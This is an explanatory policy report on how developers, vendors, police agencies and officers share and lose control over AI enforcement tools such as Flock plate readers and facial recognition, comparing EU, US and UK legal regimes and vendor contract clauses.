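# Keeping control of AI enforcement systems run by vendors and local agencies

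## The chain from developer to officer and how command over it fails

An enforcement system is an AI system that officials use to enforce the law by identifying, locating, flagging or documenting people or vehicles. Common examples are licence-plate readers, facial recognition and software that drafts police reports. Police departments usually buy or rent these systems from companies, which often continue to run them on their own servers. One officer's search can therefore use a company's computers, another town's cameras and a list of wanted vehicles that neither the company nor that town wrote.

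The developer is the company that builds the AI model or system. The vendor sells, hosts or integrates it, and may be the same company. The operator is the agency, such as a city police department, that runs the system under its own authority. The European Union's AI Act calls it the "deployer". The local user is the officer or analyst who runs the search or acts on the alert. A central principal is any body that sets limits on how others use a system, whether its developer, a regulator, a legislature or the head of an agency.

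A central principal has effective command when it can set the permitted uses, know whether actual use complies, and stop use that does not. If it loses any one of these abilities, it loses command. A police chief who forbids searches for private purposes but never checks the search records does not know whether officers are obeying. A legislator who reads about abuses in the newspaper usually has no quick way to stop them.

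### One plate, from the camera to the roadside

A licence-plate reader is a camera system that reads plates, stores the time and place, and lets users search the record. The technology began in the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s to aid terrorism investigations. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, is the leading vendor in the United States.

Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) gives three estimates of the size of Flock's network. Flock claimed more than 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities in August 2026, volunteers on OpenStreetMap had marked roughly 110,000, and a private researcher's list ran as high as 175,000. The highest figure looks wrong. DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) uses the researcher's own data to put the number in service at 123,638, and attributes the larger total to devices that nobody ever built. Flock's figure is probably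 about right, since the site campaigns against the cameras and its count is still within a few per cent of the company's. DeFlock The USA's *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026) puts traffic at 20 billion scans a month, or about 5,500 plates per camera per day across 120,000 cameras. Other vendors run separate networks, and Police1, a trade site for officers, puts the national total for all makes at about 150,000.

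The chain starts with whoever buys the camera. Flock sells its licence plate cameras to police departments, sheriffs, neighbourhood associations and private businesses, according to FOX 9's *How many Flock cameras are in Minnesota?* The camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software converts the plate to text and records the make, model and colour. Flock publishes no list of camera locations, and OpenStreetMap identifies an owner or operator for only 12% of the Flock cameras it maps.

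The record then goes to the vendor's cloud, on servers that the vendor controls. Flock says each buyer decides who can see the data and how long to keep it, but the buyer can choose only among settings that the vendor offers. In August 2026 Flock announced that it was cutting its standard retention period from 30 days to seven and requiring police customers to use a tool that flags unusual searches. The changes were to be mandatory from 1 January 2027, and no city council had to vote for them. In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley and Yu (2026) stress that this kind of control is new. Police vendors used to hand over equipment and had no live remote control of it, whereas a cloud vendor can disable a customer's camera during a dispute over fees. The ACLU campaigns against Flock, so its forecasts of abuse should be discounted somewhat,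 but its description of the vendor's technical control matches what Flock did in August.

The city police department is next in the chain, and its chief or sheriff decides who gets a login. The number of people with logins can be large for a local force. In September 2026 the sheriff of Hall County, Georgia, said he would cut access from 124 people to 24, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026).

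The department can also open its cameras to other agencies, which can sharply increase the number of people able to search them. On Flock, 1,517 agencies publish a "transparency portal", a voluntary web page about their use of the system. In *Only a Third of Flock’s Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records*, de Boer draws on Pew's analysis of those pages to report that the median agency has 12 cameras and that agencies which disclose their sharing share with a median of 217 other organisations, nearly all of them in law enforcement. If each of the 217 had as many users as Hall County once had, about 27,000 outsiders could search those 12 cameras. Hall County may not be typical, but even with 24 users each, the number would be about 5,200.

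An officer who wants to know where a car has been types in the plate and a reason, and gets back the times and places at which cameras recorded the car. Police1 notes that the officer generally needs to state a law-enforcement purpose but does not need a warrant. The reason is often vague. Among searches with a recorded reason, the most common entry was "investigation" or a related term, at 19%, which an officer could enter for a murder inquiry or a personal grudge. The number of searches makes it hard to review each one. De Boer cites a USA TODAY count of more than 75 million searches in records from some 120 agencies between January 2023 and July 2026, or about 59,000 a day.

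The system also compares each plate, without anyone searching, with a watchlist (police say "hotlist") of stolen cars, warrants and missing people, and alerts officers to a match within moments. Police in Galt, California, said an alert helped them track down a kidnapping suspect within five minutes of the crime. That speed is the main attraction, but it leaves officers little time to decide whether to check the plate by eye, whether the entry is still current, and whether to stop the car. Even a tiny error rate would matter at this volume. One false alert per million scans, a figure chosen only for illustration, would produce 20,000 false alerts a month.

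| Link | Who decides | Who can see what | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The buyer chooses the site; the vendor designs what the camera records | Passers-by see a pole; the vendor knows every location | The council or owner, by ending the contract |
| Vendor's cloud | The vendor sets the options and defaults | Vendor staff with access; each agency sees its own data | The vendor, remotely and for all customers at once |
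| City police | The chief grants logins and sets local rules | The chief can read the department's search records | The chief, by withdrawing a login |
| Sharing | The agency that owns the data | It sees outside searches of its cameras, but not what became of the results | The owning agency can end sharing, but cannot discipline another agency's officer |
| Search | The officer | The officer sees the car's movements; a reviewer sees the typed reason | Usually nobody beforehand; a supervisor afterwards |
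| Alert | Whoever put the plate on the watchlist | The officer sees the match, and often little of why the entry exists | The officer, by checking before acting |
| Traffic stop | The officer | The officer and the driver | A supervisor or a court, later |

A police chief has almost full command over her own officers, as a vendor does over its own servers, but neither has much command beyond that. An agency that shares its data cannot question an officer from another agency who uses it. The vendor has the record of the officer's search but was not there when the officer stopped the car.

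### Why instructions weaken on the way down

Political scientists and economists study this difficulty as the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent but cannot watch everything the agent does, because watching is expensive or impossible. *The Bureaucracy*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Magazinnik, 2020), separates two forms of the problem. Hidden action, or "moral hazard", arises after the deal, as when a driver buys insurance and then takes more risks. Hidden information, or "adverse selection", is knowledge the agent already has and can exploit, as when smokers are the most eager to buy health insurance.

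Both occur in the plate-reader chain. An officer's real motive for a search and his use of the result are hidden. A vendor is better placed than its customers to know how often its cameras misread a muddy plate, and it can keep outsiders from finding out. Stanley and Yu report that Flock was able to prevent IPVM, a company that tests security products, from evaluating its cameras because they work only through Flock's cloud.

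Hidden facts do more damage because the people and organizations in the chain want different things. A chief wants solved cases and no scandals. A vendor wants more agencies on its network, since each new member makes the network more useful to the others. An officer may want to know where his former partner spent the night. The principal can try to narrow these differences through pay, promotion or the threat of dismissal, or it can try to monitor the others more closely.

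Magazinnik also describes a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty that casts doubt on how much incentives can achieve. In the model, government cannot match private salaries, so it rewards staff who acquire expertise by giving them discretion. Those who accept care strongly about policy. Government then has to choose between clerks with little expertise and capable staff with firm preferences. The model was developed for a setting very different from plate readers, but a department that uses them may face a similar choice, because the analyst with the widest access may be both the most useful person there and the hardest to hold to a narrow rule.

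### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the classic paper on how a principal can see more of what its agents do, describes two ways the United States Congress can oversee the agencies it creates. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress and their staff look for violations themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and it responds when somebody complains. These rules give them access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court and help in acting together.

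The argument assumes that members of Congress act out of self-interest, wanting to claim credit and avoid blame. Patrols take up their time with matters that may bother no voter, while alarms direct them to matters that voters care about and leave other people to pay for the monitoring. Legislators should therefore prefer alarms. A Congress that seldom inspects anything is thus not necessarily neglecting its duty, and McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that the bureaucracy is highly accountable.

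The claim has drawn objections ever since. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a field still divided between scholars who equate delegation with abdication and scholars who assume that oversight solves the problem. Magazinnik contrasts the 1984 paper with the work of Rachel Potter, who sees agencies as actors in their own right. They move first, and can write procedures that constrain them in ways that suit them. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, accept that the prospect of an alarm can deter misconduct, but focus on the person who raises it, whom they call the sentinel. An agency's clients report a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful favour, just as students complain about an unexpectedly low mark but not a high one. A sentinel with extreme views may raise so many alarms that the principal stops listening. In the electoral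 case that Cameron and Gordon analyse, an alarm matters only if voters can verify it with almost no effort.

Relying on complaints has a more basic weakness with plate readers, because a driver whose movements an officer has looked up normally doesn't know about it and so can't complain. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of good conduct. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that some cases of officer misuse came to light because victims reported them, but many allegations surfaced after Flock released a built-in audit tool, which is a patrol in the 1984 paper's sense.

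Alarms have worked better against patterns that show up in public documents. Through a records request to the police in Danville, Illinois, researchers obtained a log of searches by departments across the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that the log contained more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. These searches came to light without any driver having to know that an officer had looked up their car. The alarm depended on a system that kept a log, a law that let outsiders request it, and officers candid enough to type "immigration" in the reason field. A principal who relies on alarms has to protect the log and the law, and cannot count on officers' candor.

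Patrols have drawbacks beyond the staff time they take. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, argues that public employees are especially hard to monitor and that the choice of overseer involves a trade-off. Internal monitors tend to share a bias against the people the agency serves, while external ones can make employees worry excessively about being investigated. A police department faces much the same trade-off when it chooses between its own internal affairs unit and an outside inspector.

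### The accountability horizon

Principal-agent theory usually starts with one principal and one agent who know each other. Many AI systems involve a longer chain of parties, some of whom have never heard of one another. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see along its own chain. A party generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with. Beyond that, it may not know where data goes or who uses it.

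The Danville log fits the description closely. Danville knew that other police departments could search its cameras. But the federal agent who wanted the answer went through an officer in another department, and Danville could learn of the agent only if that officer chose to mention him.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that judging a system's risk requires knowing how one party built it and how another uses it, and that in many chains no party knows both. They add that customers mostly depend on providers, not the reverse. A provider with thousands of customers can lose any one of them, while each customer may rely on the provider for something it cannot do without, so the provider writes the terms and reserves the right to change them. Their analysis concerns general AI services sold over the internet, whose providers often know little about their customers' purposes. Flock knows more, since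 it knows which of its customers are police and its servers record each search, but it cannot tell whether the reason an officer types for a search is true.

Software that drafts police reports is closer to the original case. Axon and Motorola Solutions both sell it. When a vendor builds such a product on another company's language model, each company can add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in such a chain can see only the prompts it wrote, even though all of them together shape the output. The police department using the software may not know that other instructions exist.

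More openness between companies would not fully solve this problem. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. It adds that a supplier may be unaware that it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when two companies' products interact. The paper proposes allocating responsibility based on each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That is sensible, but it requires someone to establish who the parties are. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for the AI industry using more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations in a network that contains loops, rather than a straight line from supplier to user, and they warn that private deals do not appear in it. Cobbe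 and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks and technical monitoring of use as partial remedies, but concede that these reveal only another step or two of the chain.

### Five kinds of failure, and more than one master

Documented and foreseeable failures of command over enforcement systems fall into five kinds:

1. An authorised user has a private motive, most often, according to experts who spoke to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, an interest in someone with whom the officer has a personal relationship.
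2. A user makes a search for someone not entitled to it, as when local officers looked up plates as an informal favour to federal agents.
3. Someone chooses a wrong setting, for instance by opening a town's cameras to every agency in the country when the council had approved only its neighbours.
4. A vendor acts on its own, as Flock employees appear to have done in Dunwoody, Georgia, where records that a resident obtained indicated that they regularly watched live video from cameras at places including a Jewish community centre.
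5. The model or its data is in error, and police confront the wrong person, as happened to the motoring journalist Joel Feder in a borrowed Range Rover that, according to Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*, Flock cameras had wrongly flagged.

Different failures need different remedies. Dismissing an officer deters others with private motives but doesn't correct a wrong setting, under which every officer may have followed the rules shown on screen. Better cameras would have helped Feder if the fault lay in the reading, but not if it lay in the watchlist. In Dunwoody, the city relied on the vendor for its knowledge of vendor staff. The vendor says that employees see customer data only in "tightly controlled, audited circumstances".

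All five kinds depend on somebody having settled the permitted uses, but often several bodies have done so and they disagree. Florida has announced the removal of plate readers from its state highways, and Texas has ended funding for them, which left some Texas municipalities unsure what to do about contracts coming up for renewal. Dunwoody's mayor was concerned about how many agencies could reach the city's data and had the city's attorneys rework the Flock contract, which the council then renewed over residents' protests. A developer's terms may forbid a use that a government customer demands. An officer whose council has barred immigration searches, and whose federal colleague asks for one, cannot satisfy both, and the right response depends on which of them the law puts first.

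## Setting the legal rules for each link

A legislature can place a duty on the company that develops a system, on the agency that operates it, or on an act such as searching for a face, no matter who performs it. A duty on the developer affects every customer at once, and one order to Flock is far easier to check than thousands of orders to police chiefs. The developer is also best placed to build in a search record and to measure how often the software confuses two faces. But the developer does not know why an officer ran a search, and a duty on developers may achieve little when police use a general-purpose product in a way its developer never planned.

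A duty on the agencies that operate a system suits rules about training, supervision and permitted reasons for use, because an agency knows its officers and can discipline them. But enforcing it means inspecting a great many small bodies, and an agency that may not operate a system can still ask someone else to run the search. A rule on the act itself can cover both the officer who asks for the search and the person who runs it. Violations are hard to prove, however, because someone has to find out what the officer did, usually afterwards.

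Most laws mix these approaches. The European Union starts mainly from the product, American states mostly from the data agencies hold, and the British government plans to start from police powers.

### The EU AI Act, article by article

The EU's AI Act of 2024 works largely like product-safety law. It divides duties between the "provider", which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which operates it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

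Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, contains the strictest rule for police. They may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which in practice means comparing people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past. The exceptions cover searches for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, imminent threats to life, genuine threats of terrorism, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, the member state must already have passed a law allowing the use, and the police force must assess how the use affects fundamental rights.

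The force also needs permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency it may start without permission if it applies within 24 hours. According to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm, the force must stop immediately and delete the data and results if permission is refused. This comes close to giving the judge or authority effective command over each use. The weakness is that they see only the uses for which police apply.

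Everything else depends on whether a system counts as "high-risk". The list in Annex III includes remote biometric identification and several police uses, such as profiling people during an investigation and judging the reliability of evidence. It does not name licence-plate readers. A plate is not a biometric feature, so an ordinary plate reader is probably not subject to the high-risk duties unless police use its output to profile people. Software that only drafts police reports is probably not subject to them either. The most developed AI statute in the world therefore does little to regulate the plate readers common in American policing.

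Article 16 requires the provider of a listed system to build it to the Act's technical requirements, run a quality-management system, keep documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment, register it, and correct or withdraw it if it does not comply. Some of these requirements concern the officer's conduct, although the law addresses them to the provider. Article 14, for example, requires a design under which two competent people separately confirm a biometric match before the operator acts on it. National or EU law may exempt the police from this check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

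Article 26 requires an operator, such as a police force, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, keep the system's logs, monitor its performance, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a public authority that finds its chosen system missing from the EU database must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. This rule makes the operator check on the developer without extra work for the regulator.

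Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The force must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to suffer, what the risks are, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. It must then notify the supervising authority of the results. The European Union now allows operators to cross-refer to the data protection assessment they already have to write, and has told the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, to supply a questionnaire. These changes save paperwork but may also produce assessments that all look the same.

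Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded footage. A police force that runs a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person must ask for authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. This rule is weaker than Article 5 in two ways. It allows an administrative authority to give the authorisation but, unlike Article 5, does not say that the authority must be independent. It also exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect on the basis of objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. Suppose a camera films an unknown man robbing a shop. Police can run his face against their custody photographs without authorisation, but they need it once they have a name and want to search a month of station footage for him. The exempt search is the one most likely to lead to a wrong accusation, because police have no suspect until the software suggests one.

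The operator can also become the provider under Article 25, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A police force that sets up a general-purpose image model to match faces from street cameras would take on all the provider duties in Article 16. The original developer must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It has none of these obligations if it clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. The force can then be left with all the provider's duties and no right to the developer's documents. A sensible force would check the developer's terms first and treat such a clause as a warning not to proceed.

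Article 25 also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers of models and components to agree in writing on what information and access the suppliers will give. This moves the accountability horizon one step further up the supply chain, at least on paper. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Article 49 requires providers and public-sector operators to register in the EU database. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the entries go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Regulators can use it to find out which forces have which systems, but journalists and defence lawyers cannot use it to spot problems and raise the alarm.

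Fines under Article 99 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most provider and operator duties. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to breaches of the information duties in Article 25. The heavy penalties fall mainly on companies, because each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all, and a cap based on turnover means little for a police force.

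Supervision is divided the same way. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone generally supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the police force that bought the system. The Omnibus requires the two supervisors to cooperate. They will need to, because a bad match may be caused by either the model or the officer.

### What applies now, and what waits

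The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delayed them by 16 months for Annex III systems, on the grounds that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 5, limits on live facial recognition | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 16, 25, 26 and 27, including authorisation of later facial searches | From 2 December 2027 |
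| Article 49, registration | Since 2 August 2026 on the wording, with little effect before December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which leaves out the registration duty in Article 49, in Section 5. But it does cover Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, so until December 2027 a force will have to register hardly anything under the general rule.

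The date in the last row matters most to anyone buying a system now. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the grace period depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A vendor that sells one unit of a face-search product in November 2027 can keep selling it to police forces for another 32 months before the high-risk duties apply, as long as the design stays the same. The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act, but the later cut-off lets more products qualify. A vendor that improves the matching software risks losing the exemption, so the rule oddly discourages improvements. It is also unclear how large an update has to be to count as "significant".

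Until then, police facial searches in the EU are governed by Article 5 of the Act, national law and the 2016 data protection directive for law enforcement, which allows biometric data to be processed only where strictly necessary. Article 4 of the Act, which already applies, used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

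### The American patchwork

The United States has no general federal statute on police use of plate readers or facial recognition. Federal agencies follow executive memoranda on AI, which allow waivers, and local police follow whatever their state and city have enacted.

California's SB 34, a 2015 law on license plate readers, binds both the operator of a system and the "end-user" who searches it. Each must publish a usage and privacy policy. A public agency may share plate data only with another public agency, which the statute defines as the state and its local bodies. The state attorney general told police in 2023 that this definition excludes federal agencies and other states' police. Anyone harmed by a knowing violation can sue for at least $2,500 in damages, but few drivers will sue because few learn that an officer looked them up. In October 2025 the attorney general sued the city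 of El Cajon, alleging that its police had shared plate data with agencies in other states.

Since January 2024, Illinois has barred users of plate readers from sharing data to help enforce laws against abortion or investigate a person's immigration status. Before receiving any data, an out-of-state police agency must declare in writing that it will not use the data for either purpose.

California restricts who may receive plate data, while Illinois restricts the purposes for which it may be shared. A vendor can enforce California's rule with a setting that hides Californian cameras from everyone outside the state. No setting can verify why someone is searching, and a written declaration of purpose is effective only to the extent that someone checks it. In 2025 an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that federal border agents had been able to access Illinois plate data. However,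 officers can easily appear to comply with California's rule while passing data to outsiders. If an officer in Fresno runs a plate as a favour to a federal agent, the system records a search by a Californian officer and doesn't record the agent who receives the result. The Danville log contained lookups of this kind. To stop them, a state has to regulate both the recipient and the purpose, and require officers to record on whose behalf they are searching.

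Other states limit how long police can keep the data. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate records within three minutes unless they match an alert. Virginia's law, which took effect in July 2025, sets a 21-day limit, lists the permitted purposes, and makes wilful misuse a crime for which individual officers can be punished. Deletion is the only one of these rules that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, since an officer cannot search a record that no longer exists. But it also loses evidence. A detective who learns of a suspect's car a month after a crime in Virginia, or an hour after one in New Hampshire, will find the records already deleted.

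Cities have added their own rules, often based on a model that the American Civil Liberties Union began promoting in 2016. Under these ordinances, the police must publish an impact report and a use policy and get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, and must then report on it each year. The ordinances work better for purchases, which leave an invoice and need a budget, than for borrowed or donated technology. They also do not bind officers from neighbouring towns who search the city's cameras.

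### The United Kingdom's planned framework

British police use live facial recognition widely, without a statute written for it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Forces then wrote fuller policies. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, opened a consultation on a proper legal framework. Its *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* lists fast and wide adoption of AI among its aims, along with safety and a law that new technology will not quickly make outdated.

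The government answered the consultation on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) commits to creating specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use these technologies, and a new independent body to take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. The accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses. If a force persistently failed to comply, the regulator could take enforcement action, which in extreme cases might end in a court injunction against using the technology. The regulator would therefore have a way to stop a force using it, although a judge would make the final decision.

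The main limit on police use of facial recognition looks weak, because officers would only need to believe that wanted people could be in the area. An officer could believe that of a busy London station on almost any afternoon. The announcement also praises a use that fits this limit poorly. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification requirements. The other 79 had apparently done nothing that required arrest. A law confined to wanted people might forbid such stops, or its drafters might define "wanted" broadly enough to allow them.

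William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but has questions about it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code, how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a technology is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. He has also observed recent deployments and found that practice differs between forces. His first question is the most important, since ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group against surveillance, argues that codes offer little legal accountability when police breach them. How far that is true here will depend on whether the Bill lets the regulator enforce the code directly.

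Campaigners disagree about whether to follow the EU's AI Act. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a response to the consultation, advocates a model inspired by the Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against this, calling the Act's safeguards vague at best and open to circumvention at worst. The exemption in Article 26(10) is a good example of the weakness Statewatch describes, but Article 5 supports Liberty's case because it requires prior permission from outside the force, which is a stronger check than an officer's own belief about who may be nearby.

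Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reported after the King's Speech of May 2026 that the framework is to form part of a Police Reform Bill. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would apply in England and Wales to police and other public bodies that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the Bill. On 1 December a committee of MPs was taking evidence on the wider police reforms, according to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *Public confidence is central to national police reform*.

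Police are already using facial recognition without waiting for the Bill. In November, about 100 officers of the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, began a six-month trial of a phone app that compares a face with roughly a million custody images. LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones* reported that officers would not ask for consent and that they ran 15 photographs in the first 24 hours. By then, campaigners had lost a High Court challenge to the force's wider use of live facial recognition cameras. The Bill will have to regulate habits officers have already formed, and Parliament may find it harder to take away a tool that they already use.

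### Searches that somebody else runs

In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit organisation with more than 200 facial-recognition cameras. Its software compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent matches to officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in serious crimes, and required them to report their searches. The police did not run Project NOLA's cameras or software. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April 2025 while the department examined whether they complied with the rules.

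The same newspaper reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, where councils had restricted police facial recognition, sent photographs to other agencies, which ran the searches for them. San Francisco police made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match, and Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

A rule on what an agency may operate fails in all these cases because the harm does not depend on who runs the search. An officer who gets a name from another town's software can stop the wrong person, just as he could if he had run the search himself. The rule may even make matters worse, because a department that runs its own system has a log, a trained examiner and a policy, while one that receives a name by text message may have none of these. The agency that did the search also never learns whether the name was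 right.

A rule on results instead forbids officers to request, obtain or use a facial-recognition match except on stated conditions, regardless of who produced the match. Members of Congress have proposed such wording for federal agencies several times since 2020 in the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which never passed. The bill would have covered information derived from a system "operated by another entity" as well as from the agency's own systems.

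San Francisco's experience shows that a well-drafted law still has to be enforced. Its 2019 ordinance already covered information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself. A police spokesman conceded that the requests had broken the ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty. The wider wording made the workaround a clear violation, which helps a supervisor who wants to act, but someone still has to find the request and act on it. A legislature can help by requiring officers to record the source of every match in the case file, where a defence lawyer may see it.

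Police could fairly object that a ban on using results, read strictly, would stop an officer from acting when a shopkeeper phones to report that his camera has recognised a violent thief, an outcome few people want. A workable rule would probably let police follow up an unsolicited tip if they corroborate it and record its source, but treat a standing feed as the department's own system. Under that rule, Project NOLA's alerts would have counted as a standing feed, and the New Orleans police would have needed the same approval as for their own cameras.

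European law handles these cases unevenly. The AI Act defines law enforcement as activity by police or on their behalf, so Article 5 would apply to a private network that did surveillance at their request. It is less clear whether Article 5 would apply to a network that acted on its own initiative and only passed its matches to police, though data protection law would still restrict that network. Article 26(10) requires the deployer to seek authorisation, so if one European force asks another to search recorded footage, the force that runs the software must apply. If the request goes to an organisation outside the EU, it is doubtful whether anyone must seek authorisation.

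The British plan is similarly divided, with one code for police and another for businesses. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, argued for consistent standards for police and private operators of live facial recognition in public spaces. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, recommended defining the law's scope by purpose and function and extending it beyond the police to every public body engaged in law enforcement. The government has accepted part of this, since its framework will cover other public bodies and it has promised to keep the two codes consistent. But neither code will help much unless one of them applies when a shop's system sends a match to a constable.

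### Who answers to whom

| Regime | Who carries the duty | Who checks | What penalty reaches which link |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (in force) | Police using live facial recognition; developers too for some other prohibited practices | A judge or independent authority before use; national regulators afterwards | Refusal stops the use and requires deletion; fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for companies, and for police only where national law allows |
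| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Developer for the product; police force for its use | National authorities; the AI Office for some developers | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, mainly on companies; no fine aimed at the individual officer |
| California, SB 34 | Operators and end-users of plate readers | The attorney general; people who discover that a violation harmed them | Lawsuits against agencies; damages of at least $2,500 from whoever knowingly caused the harm |
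| Illinois plate-data law | Users of plate readers who share data | State officials, as in the 2025 audit | Chiefly loss of access for the outside agency; little that reaches the officer who misstated a purpose |
| Virginia plate-reader law | Police agencies and individual users | The agency; prosecutors | Criminal charge against a person who wilfully misuses the system |
| City surveillance ordinances | City departments, chiefly when they acquire technology | The council, mostly through annual reports | Refusal of approval or funds; sometimes a court order against the city; seldom anything for the officer or the outside agency |
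| UK framework (planned) | Police and other public bodies; businesses under a separate code | A new independent regulator | Possible court injunction against a police force; penalties for businesses not yet settled |

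## Putting limits into contracts and usage policies

A police department can close some of the gaps in these laws through its contract with the vendor. A city attorney can draft a clause in days, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. The clause can cover a single product or setting, and it can require the vendor to do things that no statute requires, such as handing over search records every week. It can also set a sum that the vendor owes for each breach, which the city can claim without waiting for a regulator to act.

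Contracts have limits of their own. They bind only the parties, not an officer in another town, and drivers can rarely sue to enforce them. A vendor must obey a valid court order whatever it has promised. The city must also be willing to enforce the contract against a company whose product its detectives use every day. The vendor usually writes the first draft, which becomes the contract unless somebody at the city reads it and objects.

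### What the main clauses do

Los Angeles police have dealt with three plate-reader vendors on very different terms. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined the agreements in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), and also found that alerts had wrongly flagged some cars as stolen.

| Agreement | Protections | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
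| Motorola Solutions, contract of 2022 | No disclosure outside the department without a named commander's written direction, and none to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE); a yearly audit of the vendor's privacy and security programme | The department must give 30 days' notice of an audit |
| Axon, contract extended to plate readers in 2022 | The department is sole owner of the data; Axon may not share it | No specific terms on retention, searching or sharing with other police forces |
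| Flock, memorandum of 2023 | None that the inspector general noted | Flock may use recordings and data for any purpose |
| Flock, memorandum of January 2025 for 50 loaned cameras | The department is sole owner of the data | Flock may analyse and anonymise the data; no terms on data breaches or other liability that Flock causes |

Most contracts require the agency to use the system lawfully, which adds little because the law already requires it. A useful clause lists the permitted and excluded uses and requires the vendor to build them into the search screen, which the agency may be unable to change itself. In Austin, Texas, police orders required officers to enter a case number for each search, but *APD License Plate Reader* (2025), an audit by the Office of the City Auditor, found that some had searched without one. Only the vendor, Flock, could change the screen, so the police asked it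 to make the field compulsory. Flock expected to do so by October 2025, almost five months after the audit.

A city that owns its data can still license almost any use of it to somebody else, so the ownership that police chiefs like to announce limits vendors less than it seems to. A careful buyer therefore reads the licence before the ownership clause. The 2025 memorandum in Los Angeles, for example, made the police sole owner of the data but let Flock use anonymised data to improve its products.

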